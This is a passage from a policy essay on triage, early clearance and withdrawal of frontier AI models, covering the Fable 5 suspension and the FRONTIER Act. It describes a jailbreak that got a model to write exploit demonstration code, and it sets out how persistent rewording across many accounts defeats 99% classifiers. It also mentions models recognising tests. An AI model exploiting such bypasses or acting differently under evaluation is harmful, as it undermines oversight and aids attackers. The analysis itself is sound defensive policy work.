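3. Evaluators test the release version for each dangerous ability. It passes if it scores well below the threshold, or if it matches a fully reviewed reference model within the margin and has safeguards at least as strong.
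4. A hosted model that fails step 3 can still pass on marginal risk, if a public open-weight model is as capable, cheap and easy to use, and the total added risk is under the agency's cap.
5. Evaluators look for supporting evidence of a different kind, such as low compute for a weak model or training records that show how little an update changed.

A model goes to full review, even if nobody has found it dangerous, when it fails in any domain, when the evidence conflicts, or when the model shows signs of recognising the tests.

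The head of the testing team should certify the results, and a second official who took no part in the tests should decide whether to clear the model. Either could send the model to full review, but clearing it would require both signatures.

The written decision should give the route to clearance, the upper bound on each score, and the officials' estimates of p, H and C from the clearance rule. It should also list what nobody tested. If criminals later misuse a cleared model's web-browsing tool, the agency will need to know whether evaluators tested the tool and judged it safe or never tested it.

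The agency has to do most of the work before the first submission. Khan criticises OpenAI's proposed federal law for presenting duties as a list when they have to be done in order, and the most important ones rely on evaluation methods nobody has developed yet. This procedure has the same weakness. Until the agency has its reference models, secret tasks and baselines ready, it can't carry out steps 3 and 4, and nearly every model will go to full review.

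### Four invented releases

In these examples, experts consider a model dangerous once it can solve 50% of a 400-task hacking test. As in the earlier example, the agency clears a model for low scores only if it scores below 31%. The agency's compute threshold is 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP. The best hosted model on the market scores 52%, and the best open-weight model scores 38%.

| Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Hacking score | Decision |
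|---|---|---|---|
| Small hosted model for customer service | 2.9 × 10^23 | 3% | Clear on day 3 |
| Update to a fully reviewed hosted model | 6.2 × 10^25 | 43%, up from 42% | Probably clear, around day 8 |
| Open-weight model slightly behind the frontier | 2.2 × 10^25 | 46% | Full review |
| New leading model with strong safeguards | 3 × 10^26 | 62% | Full review |

The customer-service model has 8 billion parameters, and its developer trained it on 6 trillion tokens without distilling it from a larger model. Training used about a fifth of the compute that the threshold allows. The model solves 12 of the 400 tasks, which puts the upper bound on its success rate at about 4.4%, and it does just as badly in biology.

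Reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether to test a customer-service model at all. At the running example's delay cost of $2.5 million a day, two days of testing would cost $5 million, which is worthwhile only if testing reduces the chance of a $10 billion problem by at least 0.05 percentage points. Some reviewers would say the chance was never that high. But delaying a customer-service model probably costs far less than $2.5 million a day, so a short test is a reasonable precaution.

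The update is a harder case. Its developer added reinforcement learning equal to about 4% of the original compute. The update solves 22 problems that the old version failed and fails 18 that the old version solved, so the upper bound on its improvement is about 3.6 points, within the 5-point margin. But it succeeds in 2 of 10 attempts at a long simulated attack, while the old version succeeded in none of its 10. If two successes were spread at random among the 20 attempts, both would come from the new version about 24% of the time.

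A lenient reviewer would attribute the new version's two successes to chance and clear the model, but a strict one would remember that Mythos Preview's new ability looked much the same at first. More attempts wouldn't settle the matter quickly. Even if the new version succeeded 4 times in 40 and the old one 3 times in 40, the upper bound on the gap would still be about 13 percentage points. Reading the transcripts might settle it sooner. If the old version often reached the last step of the attack and failed there, the two successes are a small change, and the agency can clear the update. If the old version never got past halfway, the model should go to full review.

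The open-weight model fails every criterion. Its score is too high, it used too much compute, and it is eight points better than any model people can already download. A reviewer who wanted to clear it anyway could point out that better hosted models are on sale, and that criminals buy access to such models through illegal resellers. The reviewer might also argue that H is small because 20 more days can't produce safeguards that will survive once users have the weights, but defenders can use those days to patch their systems.

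Reviewers should decide this case by whether the release can be reversed. In the earlier example, the tolerable probability of a flaw was about 8% for a hosted model and 0.5% for an open-weight one. Reviewers who put the probability between 1% and 5% would all clear the hosted version on that test and keep the open-weight version on hold, so they don't need to agree on an exact figure.

### Whether safeguards can justify early clearance

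The leading model also fails on all four grounds. Its developer replies that customers will never be able to use its hacking ability, because classifiers (smaller AI systems that check each exchange for misuse) block 99% of dangerous requests.

Blocking 99% of attempts gives little protection against a persistent attacker. If each rewording of a request has an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who tries 200 of them has an 87% chance of success. If the developer closes an account after 20 blocked attempts, the chance per account falls to 18%, but an attacker with ten accounts still has an 87% chance overall. Detecting repeat offenders and making accounts hard to get therefore matter as much as the block rate.

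A clean record before release is also limited evidence. Suppose experts spend 3,000 hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past them for a whole class of harmful requests. The true rate of discovery could still be as high as one per 1,000 hours, at 95% confidence. At that rate, outsiders who spent 50,000 hours attacking a popular model in its first month would make 50 discoveries.

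There is a convincing case for testing safeguards during full review, but a poor one for clearing a model at triage because of them. Safeguards largely determine how dangerous a hosted model is in practice, and developers would have less reason to build good ones if an agency ignored them. But a serious attempt to break strong safeguards takes experts weeks, whereas evaluators can often show within days that a model is weak. Safeguards on a developer's servers also do nothing once someone has stolen the weights.

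Some reviewers would still clear this model after a week if government testers had found no way past the safeguards, since the developer could quickly tighten them if someone later found one. It would be safer to begin the full review with the safeguards and end the hold whenever the evaluators finish, perhaps on day 20. The GPT-5.6 preview may have ended roughly this way. Safeguards can support early clearance when evaluators have already fully reviewed them on a model at least as capable as the new one, as with the update.

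### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Fable 5 is the closest real case to the fourth example. Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026, and the government forced it off the market three days later. Anthropic released Mythos 5, the less guarded version of the same model, on the same day, but only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme.

No hold applied, because the executive order was a week old and its framework didn't exist yet. But according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company, the US government, AISI and several private organisations had together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards in the weeks before launch. They found no universal jailbreak, though Anthropic expected that someone eventually would.

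Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower way past Fable 5's safeguards. By prompting the model in a particular way, they got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report, and at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a directive to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that night that the Commerce Department was using national security export controls. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

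Anthropic complied but objected strongly. It said that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. By its account, the technique was to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws, and the flaws it found were minor and already known. The company warned that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

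The government has said much less in public. RANE's *Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026) gives its reported reasoning, which was that Amazon's report described a jailbreak that gave access to Mythos 5 in a way that threatened national security, and that the White House worried China could gain access to the model. The two accounts differ on how far the bypass went, but they may describe the same finding, since anyone who fully bypassed Fable 5's safeguards would be using the model behind Mythos 5.

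Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) contains the best evidence for the company's side. In its tests, the older Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration of the exploit. This is a good marginal-risk argument about the demonstration, but a demonstration shows only the least that a bypass can do. Officials could reasonably have wondered what a more determined attacker would get out of the model, since Anthropic called its unguarded version better at hacking than any other.

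That worry would justify a short suspension while evaluators investigated it. The actual order is harder to defend because it came without detailed reasons, kept Fable 5 offline for 19 days, and cut off American defenders as well as foreigners.

Access returned in stages:

- On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations.
- On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models.
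- On 1 July Fable 5 came back worldwide, and Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5.

Accounts differ on what ended the suspension. Anthropic emphasises a new classifier, trained in close cooperation with the government, that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts harmless coding work more often. It says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", although CAISI's own account isn't public. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Commerce dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. In a post quoted by Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*, Commerce Secretary Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and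 approve Fable 5". A week later, a White House official insisted that GPT-5.6 hadn't needed or received any such permission.

One of the commitments resembles a criterion for early clearance. Anthropic promised designated government partners expanded early access to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security. The promise wouldn't cover a model that made no such advance, but the text doesn't say who decides whether a model has made one.

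If Fable 5 had been held for 30 days, a full review might well have approved it, since testers had already spent thousands of hours on its safeguards. An agency therefore needs rules for what happens after release, no matter how good its triage is.

### Conditions on a cleared release

Staged access limits the damage from a mistake. If a flaw would cause $20 million of harm a day with every customer using the model, ten days of full access would cause $200 million of harm. Admitting only 5% of customers for those ten days would reduce the total to $10 million, assuming harm is proportional to use.

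A smaller release also makes the flaw harder to notice. If a full release would have produced ten detectable cases of misuse in those ten days, the smaller one would produce half a case on average, and the chance of seeing any is only about 39%. Vetted partners are even less likely to misuse the model, so a quiet preview with them is good evidence that a product works but weak evidence of what criminals will do with it. The agency should therefore decide in advance what evidence would let the developer move to the next stage, and should not count the passing of ten days as evidence.

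Monitoring works only if the developer keeps the records. For Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of customer data so that it could investigate jailbreaks, and said that the change had real downsides with customers. But with 30-day retention, a developer that learns of a jailbreak on day 40 can no longer find out who used it on day 5.

The agency should also require incident reports, which depend on a good definition of an incident. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a pending bill, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident": unauthorised access to a model's weights (including theft or alteration), harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of the model, and deception by the model that undermines its developer's controls and so materially raises catastrophic risk. Amazon's finding fits none of these, and although the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's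 *Section-by-Section Summary* adds that large developers would have to report catastrophic risks from their models, a jailbreak of uncertain severity could still go unreported.

A condition on early clearance should therefore explicitly cover serious jailbreaks, which requires a way to rank jailbreaks by severity. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it.

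Going by Anthropic's description, the Amazon technique would score low for added ability and high for ease of use. Adding up the scores would be a mistake, because a technique that gives attackers no new ability is harmless however easy it is to use. The agency should consider added ability first, then use the other three scores to decide how urgent the problem is. It should also do its own scoring, since the companies drafting the scale have an interest in lenient scores.

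Getting past a classifier isn't always a safety failure. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably innocent, so that an attacker who gets slightly past them still reaches nothing harmful. It classes all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June as minor ones of this kind. If a clearance condition treated each of these as a breach, developers could comply most easily by blocking fewer probably innocent requests, which would make their models less safe.

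The agency could base its deadlines on the bill's rules for independent verification organisations, private assessors that the government would license to examine the largest developers. An assessor would have seven days to report that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, and 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce.

### Changes that void a clearance

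A clearance covers one version of a model, released in one way. The bill's definition of "substantial modification" is a starting point for deciding when a change requires a new clearance decision. It covers a significant change in how a developer deploys a model that makes a new risk assessment necessary, such as letting users fine-tune the model, releasing its weights or adding a feature.

It is unclear whether the definition covers further training. It mentions only deployment, but elsewhere the bill counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer as substantial modifications. The Commerce Department would have 180 days after enactment to write detailed criteria. An agency running a hold should decide from the start whether further training counts, because it is the easiest way to make a cleared model more dangerous.

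A clearance should lapse for any version that has published weights, gains access to new tools or networks, lets users fine-tune it, has weaker safeguards, or has had more than a trivial amount of new training. The developer could keep selling the cleared version while the agency reviewed the changed one, so an honest company would lose little by asking for that review.

Some changes outside the company can weaken the evidence for a clearance even though the developer has done nothing wrong. Someone may discover a better way to draw out the model's abilities, its reference model may turn out to be unsafe, or criminals may get better software to run it with. An expiry date would deal with the gradual changes. Repeating a two-day triage test every six months costs about $14,000 in staff time at IFP's rates, and the model can stay on sale while evaluators run the test.

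### Withdrawing a clearance

Withdrawing a clearance may have no effect by itself, because the original hold may already have expired. If officials clear a model on day 10 of a 30-day hold and find a serious problem on day 20, they can reimpose the last ten days. If they find the problem on day 40, the hold would already have ended, leaving nothing to reimpose. Officials then need a separate power to restrict a released model, which is why Commerce turned to export controls in June.

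Withdrawal should also require stronger evidence than refusing early clearance, because people come to depend on a released model. Suppose withdrawing a model for 20 days costs its users and developer $200 million, four times as much as delaying its release would have. With $10 billion of harm at stake, the break-even probability of harm is 2% instead of 0.5%. If the probability is between those figures, officials would have been right to keep the model in the hold but would be wrong to withdraw it after release. A narrower measure, such as a stricter classifier or a temporary limit on some uses, would be better in that range.

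The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed American proposal for such a power. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026 with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and four others. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Obernolte's office, quotes one of the four, Scott Peters, calling it an improved version of Obernolte and Trahan's earlier draft. The bill is not law. In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed it as pending before the Energy and Commerce Committee, with no action since the House referred it to two committees the day it was introduced. Going by Trahan's summary, the bill would provide a way to withdraw models but no pre-release hold.

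Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". That means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with a weapon (including a cyber weapon) that isn't publicly available, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or escape from human control.

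These grounds are too narrow to correct many false clearances. In the earlier hospital example, the worst case, $360 million of damage a year, would be spread over 72 separate break-ins and meet neither limit. An agency could fill the gap by agreement. In return for early release, the developer would promise to restrict the model or return to an older version if the agency withdrew its clearance within, say, 90 days.

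The bill is also unclear about marginal risk. It excludes risk from information that people can find in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model", so a rival's chatbot doesn't count as such a source. But help with a weapon counts only if it "is not publicly available", and a developer could argue that help from a rival's model is publicly available. Anthropic's main defence of Fable 5, that other models could do the same, might depend on whether that argument is accepted.

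The Secretary would normally begin with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing that the danger is too imminent to wait. The provisional order lasts at most 45 days. A final order requires a written finding with its factual basis and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it without limit, but each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts. One provisional order followed by one final order could keep a model off the market for about four and a half months.

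| | Provisional order | Final order |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Preliminary determination | Written finding of imminent catastrophic risk |
| Longest term | 45 days | 90 days, renewable on a new finding |
| Challenge within the department | Hearing, if the developer applies within 10 days | Request to rescind, answered within 14 days |
| Court review | Only constitutional claims until a final order | Federal district court in Washington, D.C. |
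| Publication | Not required | Required, with redactions |

Developers can also ask the Secretary to rescind a provisional order, and the Secretary has the same 14 days to answer. Every order must state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary must lift it once the developer meets them or the danger passes. An order can also apply only to particular users, uses or safeguards. In June, officials with this power could have told Anthropic to block the Amazon technique and otherwise left Fable 5 running.

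Court review would not have helped Anthropic. Judges can't examine a provisional order until a final one replaces it, except on constitutional grounds, and Fable 5 was back after 19 days. Even the hearing might have come too late, because the Secretary could have taken until 12 July to decide if Anthropic had applied on the day of the order. The Secretary would have had to answer a request to rescind by 26 June.

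When a final order reaches court, the judge can overturn it only if it is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful, and the order normally stays in force during the case. This standard favours the government, which supporters can fairly defend by saying that a judge shouldn't second-guess a technical emergency. But the bill requires the Secretary to prepare a technical assessment only if the department has already published relevant methods, so a department that published none would face fewer demands for evidence. Congress could remove this incentive not to publish by requiring an assessment for every final order.

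The bill would make these orders the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials who gave a different reason, such as foreign access to sensitive technology, could presumably still use export controls as they did in June.
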